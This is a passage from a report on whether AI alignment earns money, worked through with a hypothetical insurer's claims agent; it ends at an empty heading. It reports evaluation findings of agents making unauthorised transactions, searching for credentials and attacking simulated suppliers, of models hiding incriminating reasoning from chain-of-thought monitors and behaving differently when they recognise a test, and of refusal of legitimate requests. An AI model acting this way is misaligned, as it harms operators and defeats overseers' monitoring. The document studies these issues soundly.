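| Apollo's runs with falsified labels | 36% (36 of 100) | 0.17% (17 of 10,000) |
| AISI's runs with a completed simulated attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |

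The fall from 73 flags to 34 is very unlikely to be luck. If the two counts are treated as independent, the data are compatible with a true fall of about 30% to 69%. This test could detect a halving because it had more than five times as many runs as the insurer has claims in a month. Minor flags (levels 1 and 2) fell less, from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%, and flags for searching for credentials became more common.

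An agent's rate of misaligned outcomes can depend heavily on the operator's instructions. In the office tasks, telling Sol when to ask for approval more than halved its rate and reduced unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. Those instructions made little difference to Astra's overall rate. An insurer that already gives its agent clear instructions would therefore gain much less from switching to Astra than the results without those instructions suggest.

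Astra behaved worse than Sol only in AISI's test. This could mean that Astra's improvement doesn't extend to difficult security work, or that the test partly measures skill.

### Abler agents and more chances

To complete an attack, a model has to be willing to start it and able to finish it. Astra is much more able than Sol. In a later AISI exercise, Astra took control of a well-defended simulated network in every run it completed, while Sol never did (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). If Sol had tried to attack suppliers as often as Astra but usually failed, a count of completed attacks would still have made Sol look better behaved.

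Counting attempts reduces this problem. In July, AISI reported how often five models tried to cheat in its security tests and found no clear trend with capability. The Decoder reported rates ranging from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. Attempts still depend on skill to some extent, because a model has to notice a shortcut before trying it.

The 29.2% figure also doesn't capture how mixed Astra's conduct was in the September test. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval. In earlier AISI results, published in the system card, Astra carried out such attacks in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Some of those 60 would therefore count as ambiguity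 under the insurer's labels, though ambiguity is a weaker excuse for the other 2.

An agent can also get more chances to break rules because its operator trusts it more. Suppose the insurer lets its agent pay claims of up to $500, which covers 3,000 claims a month, and three of those payments are unauthorised. It then raises the limit to $2,000, which covers 7,000 claims, and finds seven unauthorised payments. The count has more than doubled, but the rate is still 1 in 1,000 of the claims the agent could pay. The insurer should report both figures, because the rate measures how often the agent breaks the rules, but assessing the damage also requires the count. Each incident may also be worse under the higher limit because the payments can be larger.

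The right denominator for an incident rate can be hard to find. After Claude models got into outside organisations' systems during security tests, Anthropic searched its records for similar cases. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed them and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. All four happened in tests from one partner that had mistakenly connected Claude to the open internet. The rate for that situation should be calculated from the number of runs with the mistaken connection, which was presumably far smaller than 9.2 million.

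### Better detection raises the count

AISI learned of its July incident from a single security alert about unusual data leaving a test machine, three days after the behaviour began. Staff then reviewed all 122 runs with automated scans and by hand, and counted 19 actions. An organisation with poorer monitoring might have run the same agents and reported one incident or none.

Suppose the insurer's agent causes ten serious incidents every month. In March, the insurer's checks find 30% of them, and in April a better scan finds 90%. The count rises from three to nine even though the agent behaves as before. If the insurer had also switched to a better-aligned version in April, it might wrongly conclude that the new version was worse.

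To prevent this, the insurer should run the new scan over the logs of both versions. It can also plant known incidents in copies of each version's files to estimate how many the scan misses. One version may be harder to monitor than the other, so each needs its own estimate.

The monitor in OpenAI's comparison judged misalignment from the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there, so some of the fall from 73 flags to 34 may be due to the monitor missing bad behaviour. That probably doesn't explain the whole fall, because Astra also did better in tests that graded the models' actions.

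Changes in the tasks and the monitor can also change the rate. In earlier tests, Sol's rate of this kind of behaviour was about one in 400 of OpenAI's coding tasks, and the September figure is about one in 740. OpenAI may have updated Sol in between, but the mix of tasks had also changed, and the monitor now covered 11 categories of misalignment instead of six. The difference between Sol and Astra on the same tasks is more informative than either model's rate.

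Some behaviour appears only after a model has been in use for a while. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use as an agent, but the most concerning behaviour appeared only later, in monitored use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. A short trial at the insurer could also miss such behaviour, no matter how good its scans are.

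### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in deployment because it expects to be graded, or worse because it thinks nothing real is at stake. The direction of the error is therefore unknown, so both low and high incident rates are harder to interpret.

In the replayed coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is reassuring, though a model could recognise a test without writing it down.

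Apollo's results are harder to rely on. Astra showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo had only three days to test the model and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way. The 0.17% figure is precise because it comes from 10,000 runs, but more runs of the same test would not make it a better guide to real work.

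The same doubt makes AISI's 29.2% less alarming. Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that the targets are fake, the result is weak evidence of how it would treat real ones. But models from other developers had wrongly called parts of their environment simulated before taking real actions beyond their scope, so a model's belief that its targets are fake is not much of a safeguard.

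The insurer can reduce the problem by leaving the typing errors and missing attachments in the closed claims it uses as tests. It can then compare the incident rate in these tests with the rate on similar live claims, using the same scan for both. If the live rate is clearly higher, the insurer should stop using these tests to choose between models until it knows why.

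## Testing whether an alignment score only reflects capability

Developers who sell a model as well behaved can usually cite a good score on an alignment or safety benchmark, which may only reflect the model's capability. For example, a model that reads an insurer's policies more accurately breaks fewer of the insurer's rules and also settles more claims, so its alignment score and the insurer's profit would rise together even if alignment itself were worth nothing.

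A statistical check can detect many alignment scores that only reflect capability. It requires a capability score, an alignment score and a business outcome for each of several models. An analyst first compares how the alignment and capability scores rank the models. The analyst then removes the part of the alignment score and the part of the outcome that capability predicts, and checks whether the remainders are related.

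### An example with six models

Suppose the insurer tries six models on similar batches of claims and estimates the monthly profit from each model. It also measures each model's capability with a reading test and an arithmetic test, and gives it two alignment scores. The first alignment score comes from a multiple-choice quiz about the insurer's rules. The second is the share of test claims that the model handles without a departure (a failure of alignment rather than ability).

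| Model | Reading | Arithmetic | Capability score | Rule quiz | Claims without a departure | Monthly profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 45 | −1.27 | 62% | 93% | $20,000 |
| B | 50 | 40 | −1.16 | 70% | 98% | $48,000 |
| C | 60 | 65 | 0.03 | 81% | 91% | $31,000 |
| D | 70 | 60 | 0.15 | 78% | 90% | $40,000 |
| E | 90 | 70 | 1.09 | 88% | 95% | $62,000 |
| F | 80 | 80 | 1.16 | 93% | 96% | $75,000 |

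To build the capability score, the insurer standardises each test by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, so that a test with widely spread results doesn't dominate. It then finds the weighted sum of the tests that varies most across the models, called the first principal component. With only two positively correlated tests, the weights are equal, so a plain average of the standardised scores ranks the models identically. The table gives that average. The component accounts for 92% of the variation in the two tests. With more tests, the ones that correlate most with the rest get larger weights.

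The next step is a Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. ρ is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one reverses the other. The quiz ranks the models in the same order as the capability score, except that C and D are swapped. So d is 1 for those two models and 0 for the rest, and ρ is 1 − 12/210, or 0.94.

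The last step is a partial correlation. The insurer predicts each model's alignment rank from its capability rank and notes by how much the prediction misses. It does the same for profit, and then correlates the two sets of misses. A formula gives the same answer directly:

partial correlation = (r_ap − r_ac × r_pc) / √((1 − r_ac²)(1 − r_pc²))

where r_ap is the rank correlation of alignment with profit, r_ac that of alignment with capability, and r_pc that of profit with capability, which is 0.83 here.

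| Alignment score | Correlation with capability | Correlation with profit | Partial correlation with profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule quiz | 0.94 | 0.77 | −0.05 |
| Claims without a departure | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.95 |

The quiz score adds almost no information about profit beyond the capability tests, although its raw correlation with profit is stronger than the departure score's. The departure score adds a great deal because of Model B, which is the second-weakest model but has the fewest departures. Model B earns more than C and D, which are both more capable.

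However, six models are too few for a reliable result. With six, a partial correlation must exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant. The correlation of 0.95 does, but only because of model B. Without B, the models would be in the same order by profit as by capability, so the alignment score would not help explain the ranking.

### Benchmarks that track capability

The comparison of rankings comes from *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a paper led by researchers at the Center for AI Safety. The title is their term for presenting capability gains as safety progress. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and extracted the first principal component, which accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then calculated its Spearman correlation with a range of safety benchmarks and reported the results as percentages.

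Two of the benchmarks measured alignment with human preferences. MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to 80 conversational questions, had a 79% correlation with capability. Chatbot Arena, in which people vote between answers from two anonymous models, had a 62% correlation. The capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5% on average, so MT-Bench resembled a capability test about as closely as capability tests resemble one another.

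Other benchmarks gave very different results:

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| IFEval | It follows checkable instructions, such as word limits | 58% |
| RuLES, benign version | It keeps to set rules when the user's prompts have nothing to do with them | 24% |
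| Jailbreaks written by people | It resists prompts designed to get around its safeguards | −31% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the answer the user prefers | −67% |

The benign version of RuLES probably comes closest to measuring what the insurer wants from its agent, and capability predicts scores on it poorly. On the sycophancy test, the more capable chat models flattered users more, so an insurer would have been wrong to assume that a more capable model would flatter less.

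A high correlation between a benchmark's scores and capability is a reason to suspect that the benchmark measures only capability, but it isn't proof. The developers with the most money may train their models hardest for both capability and good behaviour, so the two could rise together and still be different things. Ren and colleagues found almost the same correlations when they replaced the capability score with the amount of computing used in training. That fits their view that scale alone raises these scores, but we would also expect it if the richest developers train hardest for both.

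A low correlation with capability is not evidence of a benchmark's quality, as Ren and colleagues point out. If the insurer scored models by tossing coins, the scores would be unrelated to capability and useless as a measure of alignment.

The format of a test can also affect its correlation with capability. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks in which a language model grades free-form answers resembled each other more than benchmarks on the same subject did. A multiple-choice quiz about rules could therefore correlate with multiple-choice knowledge tests partly because they share a format. In the same study, the accuracy score of BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. That accuracy score is often the only bias result developers publish when they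 release a commercial model.

The insurer should check each alignment score separately instead of averaging them. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks on up to 192 models. A single underlying safety factor explained only 47% of the differences between models, and three factors explained 77%. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more legitimate ones. Scores on the relevant benchmarks were therefore negatively correlated (−0.67 to −0.77), and averaging them would partly cancel out the differences between models.

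### An audit with a business outcome

Ren and colleagues had no business outcome. In July 2026, five independent researchers added something close to one. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models from nine developers on four safety benchmarks for agents:

- R-Judge asks a model to say whether records of an agent's past actions are safe.
- InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads.
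- AgentHarm tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks.
- AgentDojo also tests for hidden instructions, but only five models completed it, too few to analyse.

The capability score was the average of scores on two standardised knowledge tests: MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and GPQA, a test of hard science questions. The outcome was success on 40 simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, taken from tau2-bench.

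Knowledge correlated with task success at +0.60 across 20 models. The researchers then removed what knowledge predicted, ranked the remainders again, and correlated them. These are the same steps as in the insurer's example, except for the second ranking.

| Safety score | Models | Partial correlation with task success | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge (share of safe records recognised as safe) | 19 | −0.09 | −0.62 to +0.41 |
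| InjecAgent | 20 | +0.16 | −0.28 to +0.62 |
| AgentHarm | 19 | −0.23 | −0.79 to +0.23 |

None of these differs detectably from zero, but the intervals are too wide to rule out that safe behaviour helps with customer service. With 18 models, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.62, and a lower chance of detecting anything weaker. That threshold is slightly higher than the correlation between knowledge and task success, so alignment could matter a good deal to a shop without this study detecting it.

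The benchmarks are also imperfect measures of what a shop would pay for. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a weak model can score well because it can't complete the task. On R-Judge, a model that called every record unsafe would score 0.69 on the main measure, higher than five of the 21 models with usable results. R-Judge's correlation with MMLU, a test of knowledge, also depends on the scoring method. It was +0.71 when safe and unsafe records had equal weight, but only +0.16 when just the safe records counted.

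The method found one strong correlation, +0.72 after adjusting for knowledge, between AgentHarm and resistance to jailbreaks on a separate test. Both tests measure willingness to help with harm, so this mainly suggests that AgentHarm measures something real beyond knowledge. It provides little evidence about whether customers would pay for what AgentHarm measures.

### Too few models and fewer developers

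The same audit shows that correlations from a small sample can mislead. Among the first seven models, the R-Judge and AgentHarm scores had a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between recognising harmless behaviour and refusing harmful tasks. Among 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When the researchers drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

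An analyst can estimate how many models a study needs. For the same 80% chance of detecting a correlation r, the number is roughly

n = (2.8 / arctanh r)² + 3

where 2.8 is the sum of the 1.96 and 0.84 that appeared in the calculation for incident rates. A correlation of 0.3 needs about 85 models, and one of 0.2 needs about 194.

Even those numbers hold only if the models are independent, but models from one developer often share data and training methods. A common correction divides the number of models by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of models per developer and ρ is the correlation between them. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) applied it to five language models classifying software. Their answers had a correlation of about 0.52, so the five counted as only about 1.6 independent models. If models from the same developer had a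 correlation of 0.5, the 18 models in Wang and colleagues' main comparison, which came from eight developers, would count as about 11. The smallest detectable correlation would then rise from 0.62 to about 0.76.

The choice of models can reverse the sign of a correlation. *BenchScope* (2026) reports a correlation of about +0.5 between a mathematics benchmark and a reasoning benchmark across 4,576 models. In a selected group of 188, the correlation was negative, and it stayed negative (−0.625) after adjusting for model size.

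Wang and colleagues later enlarged their sample to 41 models from 12 developers (see their appendix). They gave the new models the knowledge tests, the jailbreak test and a set of fictional scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone or leak information. They did not repeat the customer-service tasks, so the larger sample provides no new evidence about the business outcome.

The other correlations were unstable when 19 models were added to the original 21. Among the original 21, the more knowledgeable models were more likely to blackmail or leak, with a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and good behaviour. That correlation was −0.16 across all 40 models and +0.07 among the 19 new ones alone. The correlation between knowledge and resistance to jailbreaks rose from +0.08 to +0.34. Both changes could be due to chance. The researchers planned each stage after seeing the previous stage's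 results, and they treat their findings as exploratory.

The appendix also contains some evidence that behaviour isn't just a by-product of knowledge. On a scale where 1 means a model never blackmailed or leaked, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.99, xAI's Grok 4.3 scored 0.70 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.19, though all three had similar knowledge scores. Among OpenAI's eight models, the more knowledgeable ones behaved better, while among Mistral's four, the more knowledgeable ones behaved worse. Those groups are very small, but a buyer who picked a model by its knowledge score could end up with almost any behaviour score.

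### Knowledge tests as a stand-in for skill

An agent that handles claims needs to plan, use tools and keep track of instructions, and exams such as MMLU measure none of these directly. If the capability score misses part of an agent's skill, adjusting for that score won't remove the effect of the missing part, and an alignment score that happens to reflect it will seem to add information beyond capability.

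*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the problem with simulated data on ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Both rise on hot days, and their correlation is 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduces it to −0.02, as it should. But controlling for people's rough ratings of how hot it felt reduces it only to 0.33, so ice cream still appears to predict drowning. This false result was statistically significant in 92% of 10,000 repetitions. A larger sample makes the error more likely, because it reduces the uncertainty around a relationship that the poor measurement created.

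The insurer's 0.95 might have the same flaw. Model B may have few departures because it tracks long instructions well, a skill that neither the reading test nor the arithmetic test measures. The insurer could add a test of that skill to its capability score and check whether the partial correlation persists.

Adjusting for an imperfect capability score is usually better than not adjusting for capability at all. *A general condition for bias attenuation by a nondifferentially mismeasured confounder* (2024) argues that adjusting for a badly measured confounder reduces bias in several realistic settings. Its results apply when the measurement error is unrelated to the supposed cause and to the outcome. A capability exam might break that condition if one developer's models had seen it during training.

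### Over-adjustment

Adding tests of real agent work can fix a capability score that is too narrow, but it can also lead to over-adjustment, which means controlling for something that the supposed cause helped to produce. *How Dangerous Is Obesity?* gives a medical example. Obesity causes diabetes, and diabetes kills people, so a study that compares only people with the same diabetes status will underestimate how many deaths obesity causes.

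In a study of alignment, task completion can have the same role as diabetes. Suppose the insurer adds a third test to its capability score, the share of practice claims that each model completes. Models A to F complete 67%, 86%, 60%, 57%, 73% and 78%. Model B does best because it doesn't close files early, which is a matter of alignment. If the insurer averages the three standardised test scores, B rises from second-weakest to third-strongest in capability. The models' behaviour and the profits haven't changed, but the partial correlation between the departure score and profit falls from 0.95 to −0.08, because controlling for the new capability score also removes the benefit of alignment that it now includes.

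Over-adjustment can make an effect look larger as well as smaller. *Not always towards the null* (Smit, Boroumand and colleagues, 2026) simulated the effect of education on the risk of breast cancer. In the simulation, education lowers the risk by reducing smoking but raises it by other routes, for a true overall increase of 2 percentage points. Controlling for smoking removed the protective route and raised the estimate to 13 points. An estimate can even change sign if the removed route is strong enough.

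That could happen with the alignment programme that cost the insurer $15,000 a month by damaging the newer model's capability. An analyst who held capability fixed would leave out the damage and report a gain.

A buyer who wants the direct effect should therefore adjust for capability, while a developer who wants the total effect shouldn't adjust for changes in capability that its alignment work causes. In both cases, the capability score shouldn't include tasks that a model can fail through bad behaviour alone. Knowledge tests are safer in this respect, but alignment training may change those scores too.

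An analyst can calculate the partial correlation once with knowledge tests alone and once with agent tasks included. If the alignment score adds nothing in either version, it is probably redundant for that set of models. If the two results conflict, as they do for the insurer, the analyst has to read the failed tasks to find out whether the models lacked the skill or didn't use it.

### What a redundant score means

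A score is redundant if it doesn't help a buyer predict the outcome any better than a capability score already does. Establishing this gives the buyer a reason to reject a higher price. If a developer charged the insurer extra for a model because it did well on the rule quiz, the insurer could refuse to pay for the quiz result because the capability tests predict the same profit.

Alignment may still have value even if the quiz score is redundant with capability. The quiz tests whether a model knows the rules, and a model can know the rules and break them. The redundancy may be a fault of the quiz, and a better measure of alignment, such as the departure score, may still predict profit.

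Alignment can also be valuable and still show no correlation with profit, because every model on sale is about equally aligned. Suppose all six models had avoided departures on 97% to 98% of claims. The small differences between them would be mostly luck, and their correlation with profit would be close to zero. But if a model with no alignment training closed half its files early, the insurer would lose far more money than any difference between the six could explain. Comparing products on the market can't reveal that loss, because no developer sells such a model. To measure it, someone has to build versions of one model that differ in alignment and run them on the same work.

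## Comparing versions of a model that differ in alignment

The strongest way to find out whether alignment earns money is a randomised trial of matched versions of a model. The developer starts from the same base model (the model after the first large-scale stage of training) and varies only the alignment part of post-training. An operator assigns real work to the versions at random and compares the money they earn or save. Outside factors such as storms, repair prices and good staff affect both versions alike, apart from chance differences, and the operator can calculate how large those are likely to be.

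### A trial at the insurer

The insurer needs a weakly and a strongly aligned version of its newer model. It could train them itself from an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. Otherwise it needs the model's developer to provide them. The developer should list everything that differs between the versions, including the training data, the amount of training and any filters around the model. If the weakly aligned version is last year's release, the insurer will attribute a year of progress in capability to alignment.

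The insurer then confirms that the versions are equally capable, using tests that alignment shouldn't affect, such as its reading and arithmetic tests. As in the supervision trial, it should decide in advance how large a gap it would accept, perhaps 5 percentage points, and keep testing until it can rule out a larger one. If the versions answer 82% and 81% of 1,000 questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −2.4 to 4.4 points, which is within the 5-point limit. A developer measuring the total effect can skip this step.

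Next, the insurer assigns each customer to one version for the whole trial. If it assigned each message separately, one version might promise a customer a hire car and the other might refuse to pay for it, and nobody could tell which version caused the loss. To prevent this kind of contamination, a trial of a new search-ranking model on a shopping site divided over 10 million users by user ID (*PageLLM*, 2025). Some contamination will remain at the insurer because both versions write to the same garages. If the strongly aligned version's persistent chasing leads garages to send estimates promptly, the weakly aligned version benefits too, and the trial understates the difference between them.

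The insurer should choose its outcomes before the trial starts. The main one could be profit per claim, after the cost of staff checks, reopened files and compensation. The insurer can also track guardrail metrics, which are measures that must not get worse, such as complaints. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes trials of this kind on a coding assistant, each with guardrail metrics and a fixed length. The fixed length matters because someone who checks the results every day could otherwise stop the trial when they happen to look good.

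The insurer also has to decide how many files staff will check. If they check one in five for both versions, the trial can't show any savings from lighter supervision. If they check fewer of the strongly aligned version's files, as in the supervision trial, the result combines the effects of the version and the lighter checking. Checking fewer is probably better, because that is how the insurer would use the strongly aligned version.

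The length of the trial depends on how much profit varies from claim to claim. The number of claims needed for each version is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d²

where σ is the standard deviation of profit per claim, d is the difference the insurer wants to detect, and the other numbers give the usual 80% chance of detecting it. On the newer model, strong alignment raises monthly profit from $50,000 to $100,000, or from $5 to $10 a claim. If σ is $100, the insurer needs about 6,300 claims per version, which takes a little over five weeks. A difference of $1 a claim would take more than two and a half years to detect.

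Measuring serious incidents takes more than five months, as the earlier calculation showed, and the insurer should also allow time for complaints that arrive after a claim closes. The weakly aligned version handles real people's money during the trial, so the insurer should keep its payment limits in place and decide in advance what would make it stop the trial.

### InstructGPT

The best-known matched versions are GPT-3 and InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started with GPT-3 in three sizes, the largest with 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They hired 40 contractors to write examples of good answers and rank the model's answers, then trained the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Contractors then compared the old and new models' answers to prompts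 from OpenAI customers whose prompts had not been used in training.

The contractors preferred answers from the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A developer could therefore satisfy these contractors better with a model less than a hundredth of the size, which would be far cheaper to run.

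This could mean that people value alignment, or that the training made existing capability easier to use. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) favoured the second explanation, suggesting that the training "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts alone. The training used less than 2% of the computing and data used in the original training, so it had limited scope to teach new skills.

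A second comparison gives a rough idea of what better prompting could have achieved. When the researchers gave GPT-3 a prompt with examples to help it follow instructions, InstructGPT's win rate against it fell from 85% to 71%. Equal models would each win half the time, so the prompt removed 14 points of a 35-point advantage. A better prompt might have removed more. Some of the remaining 21 points may come from new skill and some from a style that the contractors liked.

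Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks with written instructions. They compared each model with a version of GPT-3 trained only on the contractors' example answers. The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to that version's 73% of the time, but preferred the FLAN model's only 30% of the time and the T0 model's 27%. Training on written instructions was therefore not enough by itself to match InstructGPT. But InstructGPT's advantage was partly skill, because its training prompts came mostly from OpenAI's customers and so resembled the work on which the contractors judged it.

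The insurer's definition of alignment includes making a capable model do what its user asks. InstructGPT is good evidence that people value this kind of alignment, and OpenAI made it the default on its API. It is much weaker evidence that customers would pay for a model that stays within an operator's limits. The closest result concerns tasks such as summarising a document, where a model should use only the information it receives. GPT-3 made up information in 41% of its answers and InstructGPT in 21%. But the study didn't measure any financial outcome, and people sometimes prefer worse behaviour, so the share of comparisons a model wins can't be used as a measure of revenue.

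### Business advice before and after post-training

A more recent comparison suggests that alignment can make a model less useful to some businesses. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, with the version Meta post-trained to follow instructions. The study tested whether each version changed its advice when a company's circumstances changed.

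The study posed 20 business decisions, each with two options. In one, a food company finds contamination that is below the legal limit but rising, and it can either halt production or keep producing and monitor the problem. Park asked each question 50 times with no extra context and 50 times under each of three pressures: duty to shareholders, a financial crisis and competition. Park counted a reversal when a model mostly chose the cautious option without pressure but mostly chose the other one under pressure.

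| Model | Decisions where it favoured caution without pressure | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, base version | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (66.7%) |
| Llama, post-trained | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (8.8%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25.0%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (1.7%) |

The gap between the two Llama versions exaggerates how much flexibility post-training removed. Where the base version favoured caution, it did so only 58% of the time on average, so a small shift could change its majority answer. Pressure lowered that average by 15 points, to 43%, and lowered the post-trained version's by 10 points, from 92% to 82%. A model that chose between the two options at random would appear to reverse about 44% of the time, because its majority answer would change by chance.

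Park measured the distance to a reversal with a formula from information theory,

κ = ½ ln(1 / (4p(1 − p)))

where p is the share of answers that favour caution without pressure. The distance is 0.51 when p is 90% and 1.61 when p is 99%. The post-trained Llama reversed on half of the decisions with the shortest distances and on none where the distance was above 1. An operator could use this as a quick check, but the pattern is largely what we would expect, since a model that starts further from the halfway point has further to go.

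Whether the rigidity costs money depends on the business. A food company with a lawful reason to keep producing might want advice that reflects its finances, and would get little use from a model that always recommends halting. An insurer would probably pay for an agent that doesn't start rejecting valid claims when someone mentions a bad quarter. Neither commercial model reversed any decision about physical safety or honesty. On harm to third parties, GPT-5 mini reversed in 78% of cases and Claude in 11%, so the choice of supplier affects which trade-offs a buyer can adjust.

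Post-training also changed whose interests Llama put first. Park had both versions rank five groups in eight other decisions, again 50 times each. The base version put shareholders first in 69% of answers and customers first in 8%. The post-trained version put shareholders first in 28% and customers first in 42%. An insurer following the post-trained version's advice might lose money on individual claims and gain it back when customers renew, but Park did not measure profit. The comparison also doesn't isolate alignment, because the same post-training taught Llama to follow instructions. The base version sometimes gave unusable answers, so Park kept sampling until there were 50 valid ones.

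### Models with and without refusals

Researchers can also start with a finished model and remove one part of its alignment. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026; a different Park) compared four open-weight models with versions altered to remove refusals. They used 100 requests from each of three test sets, in English and five other languages. The requests sound dangerous but are harmless, such as asking how to kill (stop) a Python process. GPT-5 mini judged which version's answer was more helpful.

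The "safety cost" here is the share of comparisons that the altered version won. A value below 50% means the judge usually preferred the aligned version.

| Model | Safety cost in English | Average in the other five languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.5% | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 28.4% | 39.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.1% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 57.4% | 47.1% |

The paper emphasises that the "safety cost" of alignment is higher for most users in other languages than in English. That is true of Gemma and Qwen2.5, barely true of Llama and false of Qwen3. But the aligned versions of Gemma and Qwen2.5 were more helpful on average both in English and in other languages. Their margin in English was wide, so "safety cost" is a misleading name for the English comparison.

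That doesn't prove that alignment made those models more helpful, because removing the refusals also made the altered versions somewhat less capable. On general tests in ten languages, Gemma's average fell from 66.0 to 62.2 and Qwen3's from 69.2 to 65.5. Llama and Qwen2.5 each lost less than a point. Part of the original Gemma's large advantage may therefore come from the altered version's lower capability. But that can't explain all the results, since the altered Qwen3 lost almost as much and still won most of its English comparisons.

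To check their method, Yoon and colleagues trained two more closely matched versions of one base model, Qwen3-8B. Both learned from the same 60,000 examples of ordinary instructions. One then got 20,000 more ordinary examples, and the other got 20,000 English examples of safe behaviour. The judge preferred the version without safety training in 57.9% of English comparisons and 41.6% of those in four other languages. The larger Qwen3 showed the same pattern.

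This is a good example for developers to follow, but even these versions differed in more than alignment. The safety-trained version had 20,000 fewer ordinary examples to learn from, and a larger share of its training was in English. Giving both versions all 80,000 ordinary examples and adding the safety data to one would have removed the first difference, but that version would then have had more training in total.

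### The alignment tax

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the part of the alignment tax that a developer pays in capability as

tax = general test score before alignment training − general test score after it

so the tax is negative if the score rises. *SAVeR²* (2026) uses a slightly different rule for models that reason before answering. It compares reasoning scores before and after safety training and counts any result without a drop as no tax. An evaluator who follows that rule can find that alignment is costly or free, but never that it brings a gain.

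The size of the tax depends on the base model and the test. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) describes an alignment setting that researchers can turn up on one base model. These are the scores with the setting at 0 and at 2:

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 57.0 → 54.7 | 82.2 → 65.5 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 59.8 → 60.0 | 71.4 → 69.3 |
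| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 54.3 → 61.1 | 56.4 → 61.1 |

The paper calls the loss of reasoning ability slight, which is accurate for Llama but not for Qwen, whose mathematics score fell 17 points. An average over the tests would hide that fall, and a buyer who needs arithmetic would care mostly about that score. The insurer should measure the loss of ability on its own claims, with the agent using its usual tools. If the agent can use a calculator, weaker mental arithmetic may hardly affect its work.

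Researchers disagree about whether some tax is unavoidable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) says in its definition of the tax that safety training will "inevitably sacrifice" general performance. It cites an experiment that trained a reasoning model on two sets of safety data, in which the safer version lost more performance. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reviews a wider range of evidence and concludes that developers should measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss. That seems right, since an experiment with two sets of training data can't show that a loss is inevitable.

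The argument for a negative tax, which starts with InstructGPT, is that training a base model to do what customers ask may raise its score on their tasks if it has skills they can't easily use. RLHF at first lowered InstructGPT's scores on some public tests, including reading comprehension and French translation. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these losses by mixing in text from GPT-3's original training, and OpenAI reported that the resulting model beat GPT-3 in several cases. Scores in science and software engineering were also higher in the 2026 experiment that replaced 5% of a model's training mix with alignment data.

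These results show that the tax isn't always positive, but they are weak evidence that alignment itself caused the gains. The extra data may have been good training material for other reasons. A base model is also a poor comparison because it can barely hold a conversation, so almost any post-training will look like a gain to customers.

Test scores also don't capture all of the alignment tax. *Alignment Pretraining* includes the difficulty of implementing a technique in the tax, and argues that developers are more likely to adopt methods that fit into their existing training. A method that doesn't reduce capability could still be expensive if it delays a release by two months.

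### Over-refusal

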